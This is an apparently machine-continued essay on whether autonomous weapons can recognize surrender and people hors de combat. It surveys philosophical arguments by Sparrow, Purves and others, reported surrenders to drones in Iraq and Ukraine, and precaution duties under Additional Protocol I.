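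The researchers could present each pair first in writing, then as drone footage, and finally with the model controlling a simulated munition. A model that did well only in writing could apply the law to a description but not recognize from footage when it applied. One that answered correctly about the footage but attacked anyway in the simulation would be receptive to reasons but not reactive to them.

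A model's explanation of its decision may also be wrong. The explanation might cite B's raised hands when the model actually spared him because there was no rifle in the image. Testers could check this by adding a rifle on the ground and changing nothing else. If the model now attacks, B's raised hands were not the reason it spared him.

Even a model whose statements matched its decisions might not care about the reasons it gives. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as where thought becomes practical. But people can state a moral reason without being moved by it. Psychopaths, for example, are often said to know moral rules without feeling their force. And a soldier who freezes when he sees raised hands may track surrender well but be unable to explain himself. So stating a reason is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking it, though explanations still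 help testers by suggesting which fact to change next.

### The right reasons for killing

Suppose that a weapon passes all these tests and decides as well as a good soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that using it would still be morally objectionable. Their first objection is that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules that a programmer could write down. Their second is that even a machine that overcame this difficulty could not act for the right reasons, because it could not act for reasons at all.

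On one common view, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, and on another it requires taking some fact to be a reason. Purves and colleagues think machines have none of these attitudes. To show why this matters, they imagine a racist who fights on the just side of a war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the rules about whom he may attack, but most people would be disturbed by an army that chose to recruit such men. They also imagine a sociopath who kills only lawful targets and feels nothing about it. They think we should have a similar worry about machines, but accept that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

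This objection bears on surrender less directly than it first appears, because it concerns the reasons for which someone kills, and the munition does not kill B. If the munition spares A and B and attacks C, the objection applies to the killing of C, who is a lawful target. Better recognition of surrender would not answer the objection, because the munition would still have no reasons of its own for killing C.

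B's interest is in not being attacked. Article 41 forbids the attack and does not mention the attacker's motive. The private who spares B because he fears his sergeant has fully respected B's legal protection and given him what he is owed morally, even if we think less of the private for needing the threat. It would be strange for B to complain that he had been spared out of fear or habit.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would favor replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are preferable to ordinary troops,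 who are likely but not certain to act for the right one. On this view, a concern with reasons favors soldiers only if we compare the machines with ideal soldiers. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also finds the 2015 argument unsound.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, by Michael Robillard, also rejects the argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Robillard holds that the machine makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people wrote earlier. The reversed munition makes this plausible, since its rule about surrender came from whoever programmed it. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the munition spared B for the right reason, and we should ask instead about the people who gave it the rule.

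### The capacity to bear duties

Skerker and colleagues tried to rescue the objection by requiring only that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, not that they do so every time. Their argument starts from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight. They explain it as a kind of contract in which each soldier gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and those soldiers give up the same claim in return.

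On their account, a person can give up such a claim only to a being that can have duties. Having duties requires understanding the value of human life, which requires valuing one's own life and knowing that it will end. They compare a soldier who deploys an autonomous weapon to an accountant who sends a client's private documents to another firm without permission. The client agreed to let only the accountant see them. They also argue that a boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences shows obedience rather than moral maturity.

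They apply this even to a weapon that recognizes signs of surrender and obeys the law of war as well as a person would. On their view, every person it targets is an illegitimate target because no soldier has given it permission to kill him. Surrender would then be almost irrelevant to whether the munition may attack B, since he would have had a claim against being attacked by it before he raised his hands.

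The account awkwardly implies that an army could escape Skerker and colleagues' objection by fitting a weapon with a cruder sensor. They grant that a simple weapon is only a tool, so the soldier who uses it does the killing himself. Their objection therefore does not apply to a munition that responds only to heat and metal, but it may apply to one that could tell that B had surrendered. They could reply that the crude munition is worse for other reasons, and they do not claim that their objection outweighs everything else. But someone who wants B to survive would choose the weapon that can detect B's surrender, even though that is the one open to their objection.

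Much also depends on the boundary between a tool and something that targets people "on its own". The varied-signal test cannot locate this boundary, since a system could pass more and more of the cases without understanding its own mortality.

### Respect for an enemy

Sparrow's objection concerns the relation between the person who kills and the person who dies. He takes from Thomas Nagel the idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. Whatever we intentionally do to him must be directed at him as someone who could recognize that it is directed at him. Checking whether he is still a lawful target is part of treating him this way, because by checking we acknowledge that he might have a right not to be attacked.

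If the munition makes the decision, nobody seems to stand in this relation to B. But Sparrow sees that one could also regard the munition as the officer's tool, and then the relation holds between the officer and the people he kills. The officer does not know who they are, but someone who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know whom it will kill either, and someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. If those attacks are compatible with respect, the officer's ignorance does not make his attack incompatible with it.

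Sparrow therefore considers what the choice of weapon expresses. Social convention partly determines what counts as respectful. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it shows. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and concludes that using them expresses disrespect for the enemy's humanity, so he would ban them as evil in themselves. He admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

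Jenkins and Purves, in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Skerker and colleagues add that a weapon better than soldiers at recognizing surrender and incapacity could show more respect, since it would give enemy soldiers greater assurance that they would not be killed once they were out of the fight. In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced, because the usual examples, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, and autonomous weapons need not.

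One might also argue that soldiers in B's position would choose a reliable machine over a frightened rifleman. Sparrow discusses a similar argument about civilians in Pakistan, some of whom reportedly preferred American drone strikes to operations by their own army. He replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. He is right that such a preference does not license the attack, but it gives some evidence about which threat they think they are more likely to survive, and B has reason to care about that.

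Sparrow's view has more force for B than for A, because B raises his hands so that an enemy will see them and understand. If a munition turns away, he is safe for the moment, but nobody has accepted his surrender or even learned of it. A is unconscious and isn't addressing anyone, so he loses nothing of this kind. For both men, however, the missing relation to an enemy is a much smaller wrong than an attack would be.

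### Mercy toward a lawful target

So far the question has been whether a machine can do what the law requires, but soldiers sometimes do more than that. A rifleman may lawfully shoot C, who is still running with his rifle in his hand. The rifleman might instead lower his weapon because C looks terrified, or because he himself has seen enough killing that day.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible, because they can feel mercy and compassion. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus made this human ability not to shoot central to his 2016 book on the ethics of autonomous weapons. It differs from the ability to recognize surrender. A munition that tracked surrender perfectly would spare B every time and attack C every time, without making a legal mistake.

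A programmer could make the munition spare anyone who was running away. This might save C, and it might be a good rule, but someone would have adopted it before launch for everyone who ran, including soldiers running to a better firing position. The rifleman shows mercy in response to C in particular, and he could withhold it from the next man.

The same freedom also endangers people who surrender, because a rifleman who can ignore his permission to shoot C can also ignore his duty not to shoot B. Soldiers acting from anger or revenge have shot men who had their hands up, and a machine has neither motive. To weigh mercy against these killings, we would need to know how often soldiers spare people they may attack and how often they attack people they may not. The first number is especially hard to find because few soldiers report sparing anyone. Rebera and Wood (2025) hold that the conduct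 of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that martial virtues still matter when soldiers fight at a distance.

C has no right to mercy, but someone may still think a war in which nobody can spare C is worse than one in which somebody can. This view is an objection to removing people from the decision, however well the machine recognizes surrender.

### If machines only track reasons

Even if no machine ever acts for a reason, the surrender test is unaffected, because it does not require a weapon to have motives. Article 41 is also unaffected, because it prohibits attacking B whatever the attacker's state of mind.

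The duty to spare B would then belong entirely to people. When we say that a munition complied with the law, we would mean that the officer and his army complied by using it. They gave it the rule and chose to rely on its recognition of B's gesture, so they would be responsible if that recognition failed. They could neither blame the munition for deciding badly nor praise it for its restraint.

The objections about right reasons, the martial contract and respect might still show that using such a weapon is wrong. But they would also count against using it on C, and would be just as strong if it never misread a surrender.

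## Surrender to drones and robots operated by people

Soldiers have already surrendered to machines. In the best-known cases, a person was watching through the machine's camera and controlled any weapon that could have fired, so the machines were not autonomous weapons. But the soldiers were in much the same position as B, who can signal only to a device in the sky, and the cases show what operators do after seeing such a signal.

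### Iraqi soldiers and a battleship's drone

During the 1991 Gulf War, the American battleships *Missouri* and *Wisconsin* used a small unarmed drone called the Pioneer to see where their shells were landing. According to *Pioneer UAV Dedicated onto U.S.S. Missouri*, an account from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, the *Missouri* had just devastated the Iraqi defenses on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City. The *Wisconsin*, still over the horizon, then sent its Pioneer in low so that the defenders would know they were targeted. The Iraqis heard the engine, expected more shells, and waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at the drone. *This was the first time in history that humans surrendered*, from the popular military site We Are The Mighty, dates the surrender to 27 February and says that the drone's operator reportedly asked his captain, "Sir, they want to surrender. What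 should I do with them?" A photo caption from Aflo Images says that American ground forces captured the Iraqis later.

The accounts conflict. One US Navy page says that the surrender "did actually happen" and that people tried at various times to signal to every drone unit's Pioneers, possibly to surrender. Another US Navy history credits the *Missouri*'s drone, mentions hundreds of soldiers with white flags, and seems to place the event after the cease-fire. *Drone of the Day*, whose author also wrote the book *Unmanned*, claims to have "completely debunked" the story. Iraqis on the island probably signaled to a drone, since both Navy accounts agree on that, but the details are unreliable.

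If the operator did ask his question, it was a reasonable one. The Pioneer could neither shoot the Iraqis nor take them prisoner, so all the ship could do for them was hold its fire until troops arrived.

### Ukraine's appointments with a drone

In November 2022 Ukraine released a video of an unplanned surrender to one of its drones in the Donbas region. A Ukrainian official, Yatsenko, said in Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone?* that the surrender's success, despite everything that could have gone wrong, made the military think it could expand on the idea.

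The following month Ukraine's General Staff published a video in Russian explaining how to surrender to a drone. Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, and Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* (2022) describe the steps. A Russian soldier contacts I Want to Live, a Ukrainian project for soldiers who want to surrender, and receives a place and a time. When the quadcopter appears, he raises his arms to confirm his intention, then follows it to Ukrainian troops. Ukraine's National Resistance Center adds that if the drone's battery runs out, he should wait for a replacement and then walk on.

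This procedure makes the signal much easier to interpret. The pilot already expects a man to surrender at that place and time, so the raised arms only have to confirm it. It also deals with custody, because the drone leads him to people who can take him prisoner. But the procedure is available only to a soldier who can contact the project and slip away from his unit. B could do neither in the seconds after the shell landed.

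Ukraine said that it had adopted the procedure to make surrender safer. Meduza's report also mentions a video, circulated that November, that showed the killing of at least ten Russian captives near the village of Makiivka. Ukrainian officials said that one of the Russians had opened fire during the surrender. A soldier accepting a surrender at close range has to worry about such an attack, while a pilot several kilometers away risks losing only a quadcopter and can wait.

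### Captures without infantry

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its ground robots, which it called a first in history (Kyiv Independent, *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops*, 2025). According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, the brigade attacked a fortified position with aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives. As one robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians held out a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Ukrainian operators saw it through a drone's camera, and aerial drones guided two survivors to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* says that infantry entered the position only after the surrender.

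These reports all rely on the brigade, which was advertising its own success. If its account is accurate, the operators recognized a signal that a program designed to detect raised hands would have missed. Other soldiers have also written messages on cardboard. *A Russian soldier surrendered by writing 'please take me prisoner'* relays a claim by Ukraine's 16th Army Corps that its drone pilots spotted such a message in the Kharkiv region, told the man how to surrender, and detained him.

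In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had taken an enemy position with unmanned systems alone and that the troops holding it had surrendered. He did not say where or when. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he may have meant the Khartiya brigade's operation north of Kharkiv. But the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of that operation mentioned no surrender, and a brigade spokesperson said the troops who secured the position found corpses. Until Ukraine identifies the operation, Zelensky's claim adds little to the evidence from 2025.

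### The helicopter crew that asked a lawyer

On 22 February 2007 an American Apache helicopter, callsign Crazyhorse, was pursuing insurgents near Baghdad after a mortar attack. Apache crews are on board their aircraft, but like drone pilots they watch people on the ground from a distance and cannot easily take them prisoner. An American military log, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, records the incident. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011), the crew reported that the men had come out of a dump truck "wanting to surrender". The crew received clearance to attack, along with a lawyer's advice that the men could not surrender to aircraft and were still valid targets. The crew fired a missile at the truck and missed. The men ran into a shack, and the crew, with their command's approval, fired again and killed two people.

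An extract published by Common Dreams (2010) adds that the men had got back into the truck and driven north before the clearance came.

Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar of international relations, called the legal advice "dogmatic and wrong" in remarks reproduced in the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Adam Roberts comments on legality*. He said that ground forces can surrender to aircraft but must do so clearly. He thought that if the men drove off again, they called their surrender into question, and the crew might legitimately have suspected that the truck held weapons and that the men meant to fight again. Claude Bruderlein, a Harvard specialist in humanitarian policy, told the Bureau that, if the log was accurate, the crew and the officer who cleared them to fire were guilty of war crimes, but the lawyer was not.

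Roberts may be right about the truck, but the recorded advice doesn't mention it and would have applied equally to men standing in the road with their hands up. The advice also fits badly with a 2005 American military law handbook that allowed surrender by "any means that communicates the intent to give up", as quoted in Channel 4 News' *Iraq's secret war logs*.

Other American crews in Iraq did accept surrenders, according to logs that Channel 4 could not independently verify. On 10 January 2007 a helicopter fired eight rockets at a truck, and ground troops detained two people who got out and surrendered. In another incident, scout helicopters killed two of three men fleeing on a motorcycle, then watched the third, who had surrendered, until troops arrived.

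### The survivors of a boat strike

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the US government said was carrying drugs. The *Washington Post* reported in November that two men had survived, clinging to the wreckage, and that a second strike had killed them. The White House confirmed the second strike, said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it, and called it lawful.

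The government maintains that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many legal scholars reject this. If they are right, human rights law governed both strikes, and it generally allows officials to kill only when necessary to protect life, so the first strike was unlawful too. If the government is right, the law of war applied, which still protects shipwrecked people who commit no hostile act. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

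The dispute over the second strike therefore depends largely on what the men were doing. Senator Tom Cotton, who saw the video, said they were trying to right the boat and stay in the fight. Representative Jim Himes, who also saw it, described two people in clear distress with no means of moving the boat. Even if Cotton is right, righting a boat hardly seems threatening enough to count as a hostile act.

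### Wounded soldiers on video

The UN's *Report on the Human Rights Situation in Ukraine* for September to November 2024 describes four videos of drones killing soldiers who appeared to be *hors de combat* because of serious wounds. Three of the dead were Russian and one was Ukrainian. In one video, a first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers by live video, hits a badly wounded Russian lying on the ground with no weapon in his hands. In another, a drone drops an explosive on a Ukrainian who is already severely wounded and burning. The monitors worked out where each video was filmed but did not say who flew the drones.

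Article 41 protects wounded soldiers on both sides equally. The four videos are weak evidence of which side breaks the rule more often, because they came from social media and depend on what people chose to post. UN figures, which cover all killings and not just those by drone, show a large difference. In *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) counted 96 Ukrainian prisoners and others *hors de combat* whom Russian forces had executed since February 2022. It raised the figure to 129 in a later release. The UN has also documented killings by Ukrainian forces, including that of a wounded and incapacitated Russian in 2024, as Polityuk (2025) reported in *UN body reports 'alarming rise' in Russian execution of captured Ukrainian soldiers*.

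Some Russian soldiers had orders not to take prisoners. One Russian prisoner told the UN monitors that his commanders gave this order because prisoners were "logistically cumbersome". On 29 October 2024 the head of the Chechen Republic said that he had ordered Chechen commanders in the Russian forces to "annihilate" enemies instead of capturing them. He withdrew the order five days later.

### What a person in control adds

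The operators who saw the cardboard sign were receptive to reasons, because they recognized a reason to stop, and reactive, because they stopped. The failures are harder to classify. A 2004 video from Iraq shows a man leaving his car with his hands up before a helicopter kills him, but the gesture doesn't appear in the military log. The crew may have missed it or seen it and left it out. An operator can't report a surrender he never noticed, so the public record probably understates failures of receptivity.

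The videos from Ukraine have a similar limit, because they don't show what the pilot understood. People who study a recording can replay it, while the pilot may have had a few seconds and a poor picture. The monitors pointed out that the drones' cameras should in principle let a pilot assess a target with more certainty, so some of the pilots probably saw a helpless man and attacked anyway.

The Crazyhorse crew clearly noticed that the men wanted to surrender, but a lawyer advised the crew that the surrender did not count. Receptivity requires a person to notice a fact and to recognize that it is a reason. The advice interfered with that recognition, so their failure was not purely one of reactivity. By contrast, a soldier who follows an order to take no prisoners, knowing that it is wrong, recognizes the reason but does not act on it.

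Human control made it possible to hold fire in all these cases, but it did not ensure that anyone would. Requiring a person to approve each strike would not have saved the men in the shack, because a person approved that strike. The tracing condition was probably satisfied there, since the crew and the officer who cleared them to fire knew what their weapons would do and could expect others to hold them responsible. The system still failed to track the reason that the men's surrender gave for holding fire, unless the men had abandoned their surrender by driving away.

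A machine that always held fire after recognizing a surrender could spare more people than pilots who sometimes attack people they know have surrendered, even if it recognized fewer surrenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots recognize 95 of every 100 surrenders but attack five of those 95 people anyway, sparing 90. The machine would do better if it recognized more than 90 of the 100. The more often pilots fire on people they know have surrendered, the fewer surrenders the machine has to recognize to do better than they do.

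This comparison assumes that the machine's rule stays in place. A commander who wants no prisoners could remove it, and if the Crazyhorse lawyer had advised the programmers, every machine running their software would have ignored surrenders to aircraft. Some pilots would disobey or question an order to take no prisoners, but a reprogrammed machine would not. So a machine would do better than pilots who attack out of anger or contempt, but probably worse than pilots who are ordered to attack. Both kinds of failure appear in the evidence from Iraq and Ukraine, but the UN's videos don't show whether the pilots were following orders, and nobody seems to know which kind is more common.

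### Surrendering to something that cannot take prisoners

Military ethics has a more respectable version of the lawyer's 2007 advice. Sparrow cites Stephen Coleman for the view that a soldier can surrender only if there is a unit able to accept his surrender and take control of him. This view has some merit, because surrendering involves more than ceasing to fight. According to the handbook that Channel 4 quoted, most people agree that surrender also means putting oneself at the captor's discretion, and a soldier can't do that without a captor.

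If Coleman is right, nobody can surrender to an autonomous weapon, so it does not need to recognize surrender. Sparrow thinks this would leave anyone who wants to use such weapons worse off. He believes the ban on denying quarter would forbid using a weapon on what he calls a long leash, with a lot of time or choice of target between release and impact, because it would attack people who had no way to surrender.

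That conclusion may be too quick. Artillery shells cannot accept a surrender either, but an army does not deny quarter simply by firing them, partly because the soldiers under fire can usually surrender to its infantry. The objection is strongest when the soldiers under attack have no enemy troops within reach for hours, as may be true of the gun crew.

Sparrow rejects Coleman's view and holds that a weapon must recognize surrender even if it cannot take prisoners. Bruderlein made the same point about helicopters, arguing that the protection for people who surrender would be worthless if attackers could kill them because they could not capture them. Article 41 supports both, because it protects a person who clearly surrenders even if he is not yet in the enemy's power.

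Operators have also found ways around the problem. The scout helicopter crews watched their man until troops arrived, and the Ukrainian drones led people into custody. A drone that leads a soldier across a field, and can strike him if he runs, arguably has him in its power before he meets an enemy soldier. The drone in Umbrello and Wood's example, by contrast, could kill the fighters in the hills but could not give them instructions.

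The munition over the gun crew could do none of this if it had lost contact with its base. It could spare B and fly on, but he might rejoin the fight if nobody came to capture him. Sparrow worries that such cases would lead armies to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, a concern he credits to the Australian defense scientist Shane Dunn.

The dump truck incident suggests that the worry is realistic for human crews as well as machines. The men drove off after signaling surrender to a helicopter, and Roberts thought it might be reasonable to suspect that they would fight again. But they may have driven off because nobody came to capture them or told them what to do. The published extracts record no instruction to them.

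The law already accepts that some people who surrender will fight again, since a patrol that has to release its prisoners cannot make them stay out of the war. The patrol can take their rifles first, but a munition cannot disarm B and would leave him a few steps from his rifle. Before leaving, the munition could order him to walk away from the rifle, which would make him less likely to return to the fight, but only if it could communicate with him.

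## What can be decided at launch

The Ukrainian pilots could respond to a surrender because they were still watching when it happened. The officer in the gun crew example has to make all his decisions before launch. Sparrow asks when deciding in advance is good enough, and his answer depends on what he calls the leash. A weapon is on a tight leash if it has little time and little choice of target between release and impact, and on a long leash if it has a lot of time or, perhaps, a lot of choice.

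### A torpedo on its way

A weapon on a tight leash typically flies very fast or works at short range, and it selects from a few targets that someone is watching at the moment of launch. Sparrow thinks that such a weapon does not need to recognize surrender, because the person who launches it can check that none of the possible targets is surrendering, and the targets have little time to start surrendering after launch.

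Sparrow's example is a torpedo. Going by published figures for speed and range, the American Mk 48 may run for as long as forty minutes, and several other navies' heavy torpedoes for about thirty. The crew of the enemy ship could surrender during the run, and the torpedo would sink the ship anyway. Sparrow calls this a tragedy, not a war crime. He holds that the captain bears no moral responsibility, provided that the ship was a lawful target when he fired and its crew had given no sign that they wanted to surrender or, perhaps, were about to. We might wish that the captain could stop the torpedo, but Sparrow sees no ethical problem in the torpedo's inability to detect the surrender.

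Forty minutes is a long time for a tightly constrained weapon to run, since a man can surrender in seconds. The captain's decision to fire the torpedo seems acceptable mainly because he observed this particular ship and saw no sign of surrender. A weapon that flies for only two minutes but may strike anyone in an unobserved trench could hit men who were already unconscious before launch. This suggests that the choice of target matters at least as much as the length of the run.

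### A patrol with no chosen target

Sparrow's main example of a long leash is an unmanned submarine that hunts all military shipping in a wide area. When he wrote, the US Navy's research office had already announced its interest in giving a large unmanned submarine the ability to hunt other submarines. He imagines strikes months after launch, when the person who launched the weapon has little idea whether a particular crew has surrendered.

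One can still argue that the length of a weapon's patrol makes no moral difference. The person who launches it is responsible for the results either way, and a longer patrol only raises the risk of striking someone who has surrendered. That person therefore has to keep the risk below a reasonable threshold. To estimate it, they need to know how often the weapon fails to recognize a surrender and how likely it is to encounter one, given its task, patrol area and target profile.

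Sparrow points out that the risk does not rise in proportion to time, because soldiers who surrender presumably leave the battlefield as prisoners after a while. An example with invented rates shows the effect. Suppose that every soldier in the patrol area is fit to fight at launch. Fit soldiers become *hors de combat* at a rate of 2% an hour. One side or the other collects those who are *hors de combat* at a rate of 10% an hour, and fit soldiers take their places. The munition cannot tell the two groups apart. If *p* is the share of soldiers who are protected *t* hours after launch, it grows by 0.02(1 − *p*) − 0.10*p* an hour, which gives:

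*p*(*t*) = (0.02 / 0.12) × (1 − e^(−0.12*t*))

| Time since launch | Share of soldiers who are protected |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.03% |
| 40 minutes | 1.3% |
| 3 hours | 5% |
| 8 hours | 10% |
| 24 hours | 16% |
| 1 week | 17% |

The share rises almost in proportion to time during the first hour, because there is hardly anyone to collect. Later, people are collected as fast as new cases appear, and the share levels off at 0.02 / 0.12, or just under 17%.

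Long patrols remain risky even though, after the first day, extra time hardly raises the risk of any single strike. A munition that could strike repeatedly would go on hitting a protected person about once in every six strikes. The leveling off also depends on somebody collecting protected people. If nobody did, the protected share would reach 15% after eight hours, 38% after a day and 97% after a week. The munition may itself slow collection, because anyone who comes for A or B with a rifle on his back matches the profile of heat plus gun, whichever side he is on.

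The share of strikes that hit protected people could also be higher than their share of the soldiers in the area. A soldier who surrenders comes out of cover, so the munition will probably detect him before a comrade who stays in the trench. A steady rate of 2% an hour is unrealistic because whole units often surrender together.

An officer could still use figures like these to decide how long a patrol should last. If he would accept a 5% chance that a strike hits a protected person, he would have to end the patrol after about three hours. In the gun crew example, the shell lands in the third hour. His estimate for the whole area may still be right, but two of the three men beneath the munition are now protected, and he could not have included that in his estimate.

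### Whether an acceptable risk is enough

Sparrow's first objection to the long leash is that estimating the risk may not count as taking reasonable precautions. When the munition reaches B, no person has assessed whether he has surrendered, and the munition can't do so. If the duty to take precautions is a general duty to keep wrongful deaths rare, the officer may have met it with his estimate. If the officer owes the duty to the particular person he might kill, B can object that nobody considered him. Sparrow leaves open which account of the duty is right.

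The objection would be too strong if it required someone to check each target at the moment of impact, because nobody can do that for a torpedo either. A more plausible requirement is that someone look at the particular target as late as is practicable. The captain did this when he observed the ship before firing, but the officer looked at a stretch of front and never at the gun crew.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I similarly requires attackers to do everything feasible, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances, to verify their targets. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must also cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military objective or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians.

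These rules are mainly about protecting civilians, so it isn't obvious that they cover B. But in the 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC says the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies whenever it becomes apparent that the attack would violate the principle of distinction, and it treats the ban on attacking people who are *hors de combat* as part of that principle. On this reading, the duty covers B. On a narrower reading, Article 41 still forbids attacking him, but Article 57 doesn't require the officer to call off the attack.

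A bigger problem is that a surrender cannot become apparent if nobody is watching. The ICRC replies that instructions issued before an attack are not enough. Attackers must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and they cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that their autonomous weapon made it impossible. The rules may require them to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if they could use one. The ICRC makes this last point about harm to civilians. Extending it to soldiers who surrender seems natural, but a lawyer could dispute that.

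Feasibility also limits this reply. Sparrow notes that two of the main advantages of autonomous weapons are that they work without communications and decide faster than people. If the enemy is jamming every link, the officer can say that no supervised weapon was available. Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, discuss a related case in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They say that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon in isolation if he could feasibly use other sensors that would measurably improve identification. But he need not send a reconnaissance drone if the risk to the drone outweighs the improvement, for example because he needs the drone for more valuable targets elsewhere. So the duty requires least of the officer in the conditions where armies most want these weapons.

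### What counts as the attack

The officer can cancel or suspend only an attack that is under way, so it matters when the attack on B begins and ends. If the launch is the whole attack and everything afterward is its result, B was a lawful target when the attack took place, and his death resembles the sinking of the ship. If the attack instead begins when the munition's sensors match him to the profile, it was unlawful from the start because he had already surrendered, but no person acted at that moment.

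The ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation falls between these, because it counts each engagement as a separate attack. On this view the attack on B lasts three hours, and the officer must stop it if he learns in that time that B has surrendered. Before launch, he must also allow for foreseeable changes, including that some men in a battle will surrender or be too badly hurt to fight, though he cannot foresee which ones. The ICRC therefore argues that autonomous weapons should attack only targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. An enemy radar station probably meets this condition, but a soldier under artillery fire does not.

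Sparrow approaches the same dispute by asking whether an autonomous weapon is really a weapon or a platform, like a ship or an aircraft, which carries weapons and launches attacks. If the munition is a weapon, the officer attacks people with it, and Sparrow thinks it most natural to say that the officer attacks everyone it might strike. Strangely, the officer would then be attacking a surrendered soldier as soon as anyone within the munition's reach surrendered, even if the munition recognized the surrender and flew on. This would be more likely the more people the munition could strike, however well it recognized surrender.

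If the munition is a platform, it launches the attacks itself, and this result does not apply to the officer. But then it is unclear who is responsible when it kills B, since a machine cannot be. Critics have long complained that autonomous weapons would create such a "responsibility gap". Sparrow observes that anyone who wants to use a long leash without reliable surrender recognition depends on there being such a gap, because otherwise the officer counts as attacking people who have surrendered. He does not settle whether autonomous weapons are weapons or platforms, and suggests that some may be weapons and others platforms.

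The ICRC's view avoids the strange consequence without creating the gap. Only actual engagements count as attacks, so a munition that does not engage B has not attacked him, while the officer remains responsible for every strike. The view implies that whether an attack on C began at launch depends on whether the munition later engages him. This sounds odd, but we accept something similar when we say that a man who leaves a bomb in a railway station began an attack on whoever is standing there when it explodes.

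The philosopher Nathan Wood defends autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He argues that a machine cannot attack anyone, because an attack is an act and only an agent can act. In his view, a deployed autonomous weapon merely "executes processes", much as a missile follows its programming or a shell its trajectory. Wood cites the legal scholars Paola Gaeta and Jonathan Kwik for similar views.

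Wood's argument is a good reason to blame the officer and not the munition, but it does not show that his decision at launch was enough to make the attack lawful. If he is the only attacker, then he is the one who attacks B, who has surrendered.

### Shells and missiles

A more direct defense of the officer is that armies have always used munitions that cannot detect a surrender. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the law may not set a stricter standard for autonomous weapons than for weapons that people operate. They were responding in 2013 to a call by Human Rights Watch for a ban, and they thought that no fully autonomous weapon was yet past the design stage. They argue that a weapon may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to use against targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops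 in the open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognize civilians is lawful where there are none, as long as its user can confine it to such areas.

Schmitt and Thurnher say little about surrender. When Human Rights Watch raised the case of a machine that keeps attacking someone who is no longer fighting, they replied that the law already prohibits attacks on people who have surrendered or are otherwise *hors de combat*. This is true, but it doesn't help an officer whose munition can't detect such people.

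Their desert argument doesn't carry over to surrender either. A commander can sometimes choose an area without civilians, but fighting produces wounded soldiers wherever it happens. If the munition drops several small bombs on a platoon, its first strike may wound soldiers whom it must then spare. The closest equivalent to an empty desert is combat in which surrender hardly ever happens, such as combat between aircraft or an attack on a submerged submarine.

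Wood offers a stronger version of the comparison, based on what each attacker can know. An infantryman clearing a trench can see wounds and hear screams before he fires. The pilot of a fast aircraft that strafes the same trench repeatedly has almost no chance of finding out whether his first pass left men unable to fight. The law therefore does not require him to recognize them as reliably as the infantryman does. Wood supports this with the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. For autonomous weapons, he concludes, the distance from the fighting and the quality of the sensors determine how much recognition we can expect.

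The excuse for the shell has two possible sources. One is that the shell lands soon after the gunner decides to fire, so his information is barely out of date. In the invented example, only 0.03% of the soldiers have become protected after a minute. This excuse weakens with flight time and is about 300 times weaker after eight hours.

The gunner's other excuse is that he cannot find out more than he knows. This could excuse the officer too, since he knows nothing about B. But an artillery battery that shells a trench for eight hours makes many decisions, and it can stop if a forward observer reports a white flag between salvos. The officer's patrol is more like a battery whose crew decides in the morning to keep firing until the afternoon and then switches off the radio. Nobody would excuse that crew on the grounds that shells can't see white flags, because the crew lacked information as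 a result of how it chose to fight.

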